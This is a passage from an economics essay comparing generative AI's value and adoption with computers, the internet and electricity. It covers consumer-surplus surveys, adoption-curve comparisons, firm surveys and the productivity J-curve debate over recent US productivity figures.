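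Nguyen shows that the estimated surplus depends heavily on how goods are grouped. It is close to zero for having one apple instead of another and close to infinite for being able to buy anything at all. For 24 digital categories, Nguyen estimates a total surplus of $900 a month per person. This estimate allows for substitutes within each category, such as Google Maps and Apple Maps, but not for substitutes in different categories. The smartphone alone is worth more than that total, presumably because it gives access to so many of the categories. Nguyen uses the combined value of the smartphone and the computer, $1,751 a month, as an upper bound on the value of the digital economy.

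Coyle and Nguyen add that these surveys have no budget constraint. Shoppers who spend more on one thing have less for everything else, but people who say what they would accept don't have to spend anything, so their stated values can add up to more than they earn. A long list of these values is therefore a poor substitute for GDP, though this doesn't make the figure for a single good wrong.

The survey questions also ask how much one person would need to be paid to give up a service while everyone else keeps it. A post on the economics website Econlib (2011) observes that this leaves out much of the value of the internet. Online competition limits what shops can charge, so even people who never buy anything online pay lower prices. They would keep that benefit if they gave up the internet themselves, but would lose it if the internet vanished. AI could have similar effects, for example if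 companies use it to provide cheaper services to people who have never used a chatbot.

### Products that users would rather nobody had

With social media, the error can go the other way. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that standard estimates of consumer surplus take other people's use as given. If a product makes life worse for people who don't have it, they may buy it to avoid being left out, and the estimates would still count them as benefiting.

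More than 1,000 American college students took part in a test of this, with real money at stake. The table shows the average payment they would need to go four weeks without each platform. A negative number means they would pay to go without it.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| User quits and other students are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus quits, value to users | −$24 | −$6 |
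| Everyone taking part on campus quits, value to users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

The usual method would record a surplus of $55 for each TikTok user, yet the average user would pay $24 for the whole campus to quit. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that fear of missing out is the most common reason students give for staying on a platform they would like everyone to leave. The researchers also asked about the Maps app for comparison, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without it.

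This result calls for caution because college students may feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older users do, and because a four-week break on one campus is very different from a world without the platform. The students' answers also varied with the question. Some 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having TikTok on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on having it on campus, and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The case for a trap is much stronger for TikTok, since the average value for Instagram is close to zero.

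Even so, a positive willingness to accept doesn't prove that users are glad a product exists. Habit may add to the problem. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. The surveys of AI users covered only the case where one person gives up the tools while others keep them, so they could not identify users who would rather the tools didn't exist. For example, a student whose classmates all use chatbots for their essays might demand a lot of money to stop, and still prefer that nobody had them.

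## Comparing how fast technologies spread

Nobody ran cash-offer surveys in 1984, so it is hard to compare what early computers were worth to their users with what AI is worth today. Counting users is easier, and the American government has counted computer users since that year. An adoption curve plots the share of a population that uses a technology against the years since it became available. Most of these curves are S-shaped. They rise slowly while the technology is expensive or unfamiliar, then steeply, and level off once most people who want it have it. Economists often describe them with a logistic formula:

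Share using the technology = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here *t* is the number of years since the start, the ceiling is the highest share the technology will reach, *m* is the year in which it reaches half that share, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

Anyone who draws an adoption curve has to choose a starting year, what counts as use, and whether to count people, households, workers or firms. For AI, each choice can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

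### The starting year

Generative AI spread about twice as fast as the personal computer or the internet, by the count in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Nearly 40% of adults used generative AI after two years, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three. The paper counts from the first mass-market version of each technology, which it takes to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI figure comes from a survey of more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, conducted in August and November 2024, that copied the wording of the government's old questions about computers.

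The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) raises the figure for late 2024 to 45%, which widens AI's lead. The revision equals about seven months of growth at AI's recent pace, so small differences between curves are unreliable.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from an earlier date, that of what they call the first usable product. They choose the Apple II and its rivals in 1977 for computers, and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019, for AI. They keep 1995 as the starting date for the internet. The table applies both sets of dates to the share of workers who use each technology for their job.

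| | Share of workers | Years since IBM PC, 1995 internet, ChatGPT | Years since Apple II, 1995 internet, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1984 | 25% | 3 | 7 |
| Computers, 1993 | 46% | 12 | 16 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Internet, 2000 | 26% | 5 | 5 |
| Internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 33% | 2 | 5 |
| Generative AI, 2026 | 45% | 4 | 7 |

The same survey data can support either the claim that AI spread twice as fast as the internet or the claim that it spread about as fast, depending on the start date chosen for AI. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release, 45% of workers used AI in year four, compared with somewhere between 16% and 26% for the internet in its fourth year. If it starts with GPT-2's release, AI reached 45% in year seven, while the internet had reached 42% in year six.

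The comparison with computers hardly changes, because Esposito and Zhang moved both starting dates back by three or four years. AI is well ahead with either set of dates. If anything, the table overstates how fast the personal computer spread, because the government asked people whether they used "a computer" at work. Some who said yes in 1984 were probably using terminals connected to a mainframe, which offices had before anyone sold a personal computer.

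GPT-2 is a questionable starting point for AI. Anybody with enough money could buy an Apple II in a shop, whereas GPT-2 interested mainly researchers and programmers. And if AI's spread is measured from a product that few people could use, the internet's should be measured from before 1995 too, since researchers had been sending email for about two decades by then. That would make the internet look slower and restore some of AI's lead. ChatGPT seems a better starting point, but a comparison that doesn't need a starting year would be better still.

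### Comparing steepness instead

Moving the starting year shifts the whole curve sideways, which changes *m* but not how steep the curve is. So one solution is to compare how many percentage points each technology gained per year while it was spreading.

This also makes it easier to include smartphones, which are hard to date because business users had phones with email years before the iPhone. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in the spring of 2011 and 64% in the autumn of 2014. The newest figures for AI are in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, from the quarterly tracker by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Use rose from 44.6% of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

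| Percentage points gained per year | People | Workers, for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 2.6 (1984–2003) | 2.3 (1984–1993) |
| Internet | 8 (1997–2002) | 6.5 (1997–2001) |
| Smartphones | 8.5 (2011–2014) | No series |
| Generative AI | 10 (2024–2026) | 7 (2024–2026) |

By this measure AI is spreading slightly faster than the internet and smartphones did, and three or four times as fast as computers did. An S-curve is steepest in the middle, so the measured speed depends on which part of the curve each period covers. Fitting the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100% allows for this and gives the same order, with a *k* of about 0.40 for AI, 0.36 for the internet, 0.35 for smartphones and 0.12 for computers.

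AI's lead over the internet is too small to be sure of. The internet figures for the general population cover all ages, while the AI survey leaves out everyone over 64, which probably raises AI's figures. Internet use at work jumped by 16 points between 2000 and 2001, which may partly reflect a change in how the government asked the question. Through 2000, internet use at work grew by only about 3 points a year, half of AI's pace. The AI series also covers less than two years, and adoption could level off at 70% or at 95%. Internet adoption slowed a lot after 60% and took about two more decades to reach 90%.

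Cloud computing has no comparable series for individuals, because people use it without knowing it whenever they open an app, but firms know which services they buy. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 19% of EU firms with at least ten employees paid for cloud services in 2014 and 45% in 2023, a gain of about 3 points a year. Eurostat's surveys also show that AI use rose from 8% of firms in 2023 to 20% in 2025, or about 6 points a year. AI seems to be spreading through European firms twice as fast as the cloud did. However, the surveys counted firms as cloud users only if they paid, while firms using free tools could count as AI users.

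### Any use and heavy use

Most of these surveys count people as users whether they tried a chatbot once or work with one all day. In the 2024 survey, 39.6% of adults said they used generative AI, including 7.3% who had not used it in the previous week and 9.2% who had used it every day that week. More recently, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week and about a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults are users, about 15% of adults use AI every day.

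At work the gap is wider. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three series from the tracker:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

This is roughly six hours of assisted work in a 40-hour week for each worker who used AI. Hours grew by about 54% and the number of users by about 39%, so the typical user is also relying on AI more. The hours are approximate because people recalled from memory how many days they used AI and for how long each day.

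Bick and colleagues describe this pattern as widespread but shallow. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), they showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. Adoption ranged from 87% among computer scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. But among single tasks, such as preparing research reports, fewer than 3% had a majority of workers using AI. Even among people doing the same task, some used AI and others didn't, and those who had used it for at least six months used it for more tasks. This suggests that use will deepen with practice, even if the number of users stops growing.

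It is hard to say whether computer use was equally shallow at this stage, because the questions about hours are new. For electricity, a rough equivalent is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which Esposito and Zhang put at a tenth in 1904, eight years after the power line from Niagara Falls opened. AI's spread looks less exceptional when judged by intensity of use rather than by the number of users, although hours of work with some help from AI are a much looser measure than factory power from electric motors.

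Adoption estimates for one country in one year can differ widely depending on how adoption is defined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts generative AI at 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. The same chapter ranks the United States 24th in the world, with adoption of 28.3%, about half of what the tracker shows for Americans at around that time. A comparison that takes one technology's figure from one of these sources and another technology's figure from the other could give very different answers depending on which source is used for which technology.

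### Workers and firms

Firms report much less AI use than workers do. The main source for firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out to American employers every two weeks. At first the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it changed that phrase to "any of its business functions". The old wording was not meant to include simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

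The figures below come from Esposito and Zhang and from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the bureau's results.

| Survey period | What the bureau asked about | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | The same | 10% |
| Early November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
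| Late September 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| Late October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

If results from the first two questions are plotted as one line, AI use appears to rise by more than 70% in about a month, mostly because the question changed. The growth from 17.3% to 24.6% under the second wording is real, and amounts to about 8 percentage points a year.

The last row reflects an executive order of September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the new question still includes the technology's former name. So far the change seems to have had little effect on the share of firms that answer yes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share unsure whether they use AI has risen to 13.9%, but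 nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

Firms have predicted their own AI use accurately. Federal Reserve economists (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use matched those plans by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the following winter firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. The actual share was 21.7% at the end of June 2026.

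That working paper also helps explain the gap between firms and workers. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Each firm counts equally in the first figure, whether it has three staff or 30,000, and large firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five.

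In November 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. So at least 9% of workers must have been using AI at employers that reported no use, unless one of the surveys is wrong or the difference comes from groups the firm survey doesn't cover, such as government employees. The true share is probably higher, since many people at AI-using firms don't use it. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the storage company Box, who saw the same pattern in the early 2010s, when employees frustrated with their company's software signed up for Box on their own and the IT department often found out later.

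Other surveys of firms give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that over a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so their answers are weak evidence about ordinary businesses.

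FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data cover only customers of Ramp, a spending-management platform. Because these firms have already adopted modern financial software, they are likely to be keener on new technology than most. The Census figure is the best one for firms in general, and the one to compare with historical data on firms. Comparing it with the share of workers who used computers in 1984, as people sometimes do, mixes data on firms with data on workers.

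### Why AI could spread so quickly

In 1981, people who wanted to try a personal computer had to buy one for well over a thousand dollars. Internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. To use ChatGPT, people only had to open a website on a device they already owned. David Deming told the Harvard Gazette, in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that computers and the internet were "base layers" for generative AI, and that AI could be seen as a complementary innovation to the internet. Cloud computing was another layer, because AI companies could rent servers for millions of new users without first building all the data centres themselves.

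Generative AI's lead over computers is larger at home, where cost matters most, than at work. In the 2024 survey, 34% of adults used generative AI outside work after two years, whereas only 5% used a computer at home after three. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, the original version of the study found nearly equal use, at 27% for AI and 25% for computers. The revised version raised the AI figure to 33%, but AI's lead is still far larger at home.

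AI has spread quickly partly because earlier technologies had already spread, so its speed is not evidence that it matters more than they do. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 1995, most Americans could not have used it, however good it was. Electricity required running a wire to every building, and Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that it took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farms.

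Low cost also makes adoption weaker evidence of value. A family that spent two weeks' wages on a computer must have expected a lot from it, while someone can become an AI user out of mild curiosity. This fits the finding that half of American users would have given up all their AI tools for a month for less than $12. Software that runs on existing devices can spread even faster than AI without mattering much. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, signed up 100 million people in five days in 2023. A fairer test of AI's appeal would be to compare its spread with that of other free services that ran on devices people already had, such as web search in the early 2000s or social media around 2010.

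Existing devices let people start using AI quickly, but they don't explain why people kept using it. Appel and colleagues also credit AI's usefulness, its rapid improvement, and its ease of use, since people can operate it by typing or speaking, without training. The share of workers who use AI every week has kept rising for two years, which curiosity alone would not explain.

### Differences between countries

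In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much longer period, examining 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, falling from an average of more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet. A fast start for AI therefore continues a trend that began long before it, and we should expect the next technology to arrive quickly too.

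In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri then separated two ways a country can fall behind. It can get a technology late, which moves its adoption curve to the right, or use less of the technology once it has it, which lowers the curve. They found that over two centuries the lags of poor countries had moved closer to those of rich ones, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. In their model, late arrival explains much of the divergence in countries' incomes in the nineteenth century, and lower intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth.

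AI has brought the first of these trends close to its limit, since a new chatbot can become available in most of the world on the same day. But countries still differ in how intensively they use AI. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. These figures cover only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer another chatbot. But Stanford HAI, using different data, also finds that AI adoption rises with income per person.

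Missing devices and slow connections could explain much of the gap in AI use between Singapore and Nigeria, but not the gap between the United States and Europe, where nearly everybody has had devices and fast connections for years. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find large differences in AI use between the two regions, and among European countries. Variation in the workforce and in the mix of firms accounts for an important part of these differences. AI use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage employees to use it.

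## Allowing for the delay between adoption and productivity gains

At least a quarter of American workers were using a computer in July 1987, when Robert Solow remarked in a book review that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in output per hour then slowed further, to 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1% between 1950 and 1972. AI raises the same puzzle today, because 62% of American adults use it but economists disagree about whether it has affected output per hour at all.

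David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes three explanations for Solow's puzzle. The statistics might have missed productivity gains from computers, enthusiasts might have oversold the technology, or the gains might need decades of adjustment. David thinks there is some truth in all three.

Missed gains can explain a slowdown only if the statistics became less accurate over time, and there are signs that they did. Statisticians tend to add new products to their price indices after the steepest price falls, and the number of products was growing rapidly. American shops sold 5 styles of running shoe in the early 1970s and 285 by the late 1990s. But the part of the error that economists could measure was too small to account for the slowdown. The economy's shift towards services and construction, whose output is hard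 to measure, explained at most about 12% of the slowdown.

David considers whether computers were oversold, citing Daniel Sichel's argument that computers and software earned too small a share of national income to add much to growth. He replies that even if Sichel is right, this doesn't explain why growth in total factor productivity collapsed. David attributes the collapse to the long adjustment to new technology, and the evidence for this comes from factories a century earlier.

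### How factories switched to electricity

In a steam-powered factory, the overhead shafts and belts that drove the machines turned all day, even when only one machine was working. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that friction in the shafts and belts wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

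In the 1890s, factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors. A department could now shut down its machines without stopping the others, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so this reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers in the 1890s mostly advised against this because it required five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor had to handle its machine's peak load instead of the average load of a group. But without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up the shafts, and lamps could go where the belts had been. In 1901 the engineer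 F. B. Crocker reported that factories often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Usual arrangement of motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | One in place of the steam engine |
| 1899 | Under 5% | One for each group of machines |
| 1909 | 25% | One for each group of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | Groups, with single-machine motors spreading |
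| 1929 | 78% | One for each machine |

The shares come from official counts of horsepower. Nobody counted the arrangements, so Devine inferred them from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity.

The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that it rarely paid to scrap a usable building full of shafts, so many firms waited until they needed a new one. The investment boom of the 1920s let them build single-storey factories that materials could move straight through. Other industries also had to change. In 1904 the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take a motor. Most factories with motors still generated their own electricity in 1909, and power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914.

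Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first power stations opened. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

David compared this history with that of the computer. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By that measure, computers were at the stage when Solow wrote that factory electrification had reached in about 1900, when the effect of electricity would not have shown up in productivity statistics either.

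### The productivity J-curve

When a factory owner in 1922 paid people to rearrange machines, the national accounts recorded their wages but not the better-organised factory they created. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use this omission to explain delayed productivity gains. A new technology needs complementary investment in training, redesign and supporting inventions, but statisticians count little of it as output, so firms look less productive than they are while they are investing. The investment later helps them make more goods, which statisticians credit to higher productivity because they never counted the investment as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, so the economists call this the productivity J-curve.

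Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars at constant prices. In the first period, a firm uses labour and machines worth 100 to make goods worth 100. In the second period, it adopts a new technology. Some staff work on training and redesign worth 10, so the firm makes goods worth only 90. In the third period, all staff make goods again, and output reaches 115. The training and redesign are out of date by the end of the third period, so they count as an input of 10 in that period.

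| | 1: Before | 2: Investing | 3: Harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Training and redesign made (unmeasured) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Labour and machines used | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Training and redesign used (unmeasured) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Measured productivity | 100/100 = 1.00 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 115/100 = 1.15 |
| True productivity | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/100 = 1.00 | 115/110 = 1.05 |

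In this table, measured total factor productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, while true total factor productivity stays flat and then rises by 4.5%. Output per hour really is 15% higher in the third period than in the first, because the same staff make more goods. But part of that gain is a return on the firm's earlier spending, so it is a mistake to credit the technology with all of it.

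The errors shrink if investment is steady. If the firm produced another 10 of training and redesign in the third period, it would make goods worth 105. Measured productivity would then be 1.05, almost exactly right, because the unmeasured output and input would nearly cancel. The J-curve therefore matters most when firms suddenly start or stop investing.

There is good evidence that firms make this kind of hidden investment. In the 1990s, firms that bought a lot of computers seemed to earn implausibly high returns on them. David reports that most of the excess return disappeared once researchers allowed for the firms' training programmes, better-educated staff and reorganisations. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, and much of the extra cost was the time people spent learning to use it.

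### Evidence against a predictable delay

The surge in American factories in the 1920s, the standard example of a delayed productivity gain, seems to have been unusual. The five-country study *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* found no general productivity bonus from electric power. It concludes that general-purpose technologies are of limited use for predicting growth, because the gains varied so much across both industries and countries.

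Countries that electrified to a similar degree could see very different productivity gains. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War, but in American manufacturing it had grown by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

David and Wright attribute much of the difference to labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and American industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. The country also had a growing supply of high school graduates, who could learn new routines quickly. If this is right, some of the surge would have happened without electric motors, and a country can wait decades for a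 surge that turns out to be small.

Supporters of the J-curve can reply that the other countries gained less because they made less complementary investment. That may be true, but if the size of the gains is the only evidence of the investment, no result could count against the theory. Blockchain enthusiasts could use the same argument to explain why the technology has done so little for productivity, however long its effect stayed small.

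Computers provide a better test, because David had been predicting delayed gains since 1989 and American productivity growth nearly doubled after 1995. This was a real but partial success for the theory. Much of the acceleration came from faster progress in making chips, which had little to do with offices learning to use computers, and the boom lasted only about nine years. David and Wright thought history could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge had to come.

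### Telling a delay from a failure

A delayed success and a failure look the same in the national figures for years, but they should look different inside firms and industries.

| | If the gains are delayed | If the technology has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have reorganised around it | Already produce more | Do no better than other firms |
| Training and redesign | Firms keep investing | Firms give up |
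| Industries that use it most | Pull ahead after adopting it | Show no change |
| Forecasts | Gains arrive by a date set in advance | Supporters keep moving the date |

Electricity passed the first of these tests early. Crocker reported output gains of 20% to 30% two decades before the national surge in productivity. Factories with good results were more likely to tell an engineering society about them, so his cases weren't a random sample, but a useless technology would probably have produced few such cases.

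Comparing industries can also mislead, because productive industries often adopt new technology first. Early adopters' higher productivity is therefore evidence of the technology's effect only if their lead appears or grows after adoption.

### American productivity since 2022

Brynjolfsson estimates that American output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises his argument, which appeared in the *Financial Times*. Revised figures had lowered job growth by about 403,000, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, so employers were producing more with fewer workers than previously thought. Brynjolfsson concluded that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". The economist Alex Imas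 also came to see signs of AI in the national figures after the revisions, according to the March 2026 update of his running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Brynjolfsson has a business interest in the question because he co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI, but he also says that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

Others found a smaller increase. *The Economist* estimated growth of about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average of 2%, in an article republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The newest official figure is 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports faster growth in the third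 quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures vary too much to draw conclusions from one of them.

Productivity growth of 2.1% is well above the 1.5% a year of the 2010s (Syverson 2026, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*), but ordinary by the standards of the past century. Comparisons with 2020 and 2021 are best avoided, because Syverson thinks the large swing in productivity during the pandemic was mostly a measurement problem.

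### Rival explanations

Output per hour might be rising because companies are spending so much on building data centres, whether or not anyone uses AI productively. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much this spending has raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, the estimated effect of the building boom on GDP was only about 0.3%, mostly because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Adding the stock market boom brings the effect to 0.6%. That is too little to explain several years of faster productivity growth, especially since some of the extra output required extra hours of work.

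Another possibility is that firms are shedding workers they didn't need. Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. Output itself is growing about as fast as before, but labour input is growing 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year. Luck argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 while they waited for demand to recover, and have since managed with fewer. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the weakest growth in hours worked.

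This last result is weaker than it sounds, because an industry with unusually many workers is likely to return to normal whatever the reason. Hours would also grow slowly if AI were replacing workers. But Luck tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted where growth in hours slowed after 2022 or where productivity accelerated through 2024.

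Other comparisons of industries give slightly more support to the idea that AI has raised productivity. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth, but that AI explained little of the national pickup, most of which came from a few industries. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found in its baseline model that AI raised productivity, though an alternative model gave reason for caution. The economist Ernie Tedeschi also found faster productivity growth in industries that use a lot of AI, but Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026) reports that those industries pulled ahead before the pandemic, when hardly anyone used large language models.

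According to McAfee in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks the national figures now show the effects of the machine learning that companies adopted in the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear in them. His explanation fits this timing and may be right, but we would also see an early lead if productive industries adopt every new technology first.

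The strongest evidence against a harvest phase comes from total factor productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of this measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. Luck reports that it grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Tedeschi found that total factor productivity had barely changed and that firms were making more use of the capital they already had. In the J-curve, total factor productivity looks too high during the harvest, as it did in the third period of the example. If the United States were in this phase, the measure should be rising quickly.

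Flat total factor productivity doesn't show that AI has failed, because the J-curve theory predicts weak figures while firms are still investing. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers see a similar pattern in the mid-1990s, when output per hour also began to accelerate ahead of total factor productivity. But if firms are still investing, the J-curve can't also explain why output per hour has sped up. Surplus workers and heavier use of existing equipment explain the acceleration better.

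### What firms and workers report

The evidence from individual tasks is much more favourable. Baily and colleagues cite experiments in which AI assistants made call centre staff 14% more productive and helped programmers finish tasks about 56% faster. But they also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their earnings.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups, which helps to reconcile these findings. In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026), he said that most firms have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. A third group, he said, has hired people to find uses for AI but has seen no results yet, so its productivity has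 fallen. This group is in the investment phase of the J-curve. If Furman's rough guess of 10% is about right, AI resembles electricity in 1901, when some factories had already made large gains and most had not changed.

Workers' own estimates in the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming imply that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026. If people had used all that time to produce more, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. This would account for a little over half of the extra growth since 2022 on Luck's figures. Furman's estimate is much lower, at about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. People may exaggerate the time they save, or spend it on something other than extra work. Electric motors saved coal but did little for output until managers rearranged the factory. Saving twenty minutes on a report may likewise add little to output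 until managers change what the writer does next.

In November 2026 Furman wrote that AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also think the effect on national productivity has been small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

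A delay seems to be the best explanation of the evidence. Some firms already show gains while others are still investing in learning to use AI, as we would expect if productivity gains lag adoption. The mixed results for industries are the main reason for doubt, but Luck's data stop in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will be a much better test. If the industries that use AI most still don't show larger productivity gains in those years, weak early models will be a less plausible explanation for the delay.

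Brynjolfsson has at least accepted a deadline, in a bet with Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon doubted it because the average in the 2010s had been 1.1%. Furman calculated in July 2026 that growth had averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, so Brynjolfsson needs an average of only about 1.3% a year for the rest of the decade. He could win even if AI adds almost nothing more to growth before 2030.

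## Comparing effects on work, politics and mental health

A country's output per hour can rise while clerks lose their jobs, voters stop trusting the government and students become depressed. Cash-offer surveys also miss most of these effects, because someone deciding how much money they would accept to give up their phone for a month has no reason to consider how phones affect elections. Economists study such effects one at a time, and the main difficulty is separating what a technology caused from what would have happened anyway.

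### Computers, pencils and pay

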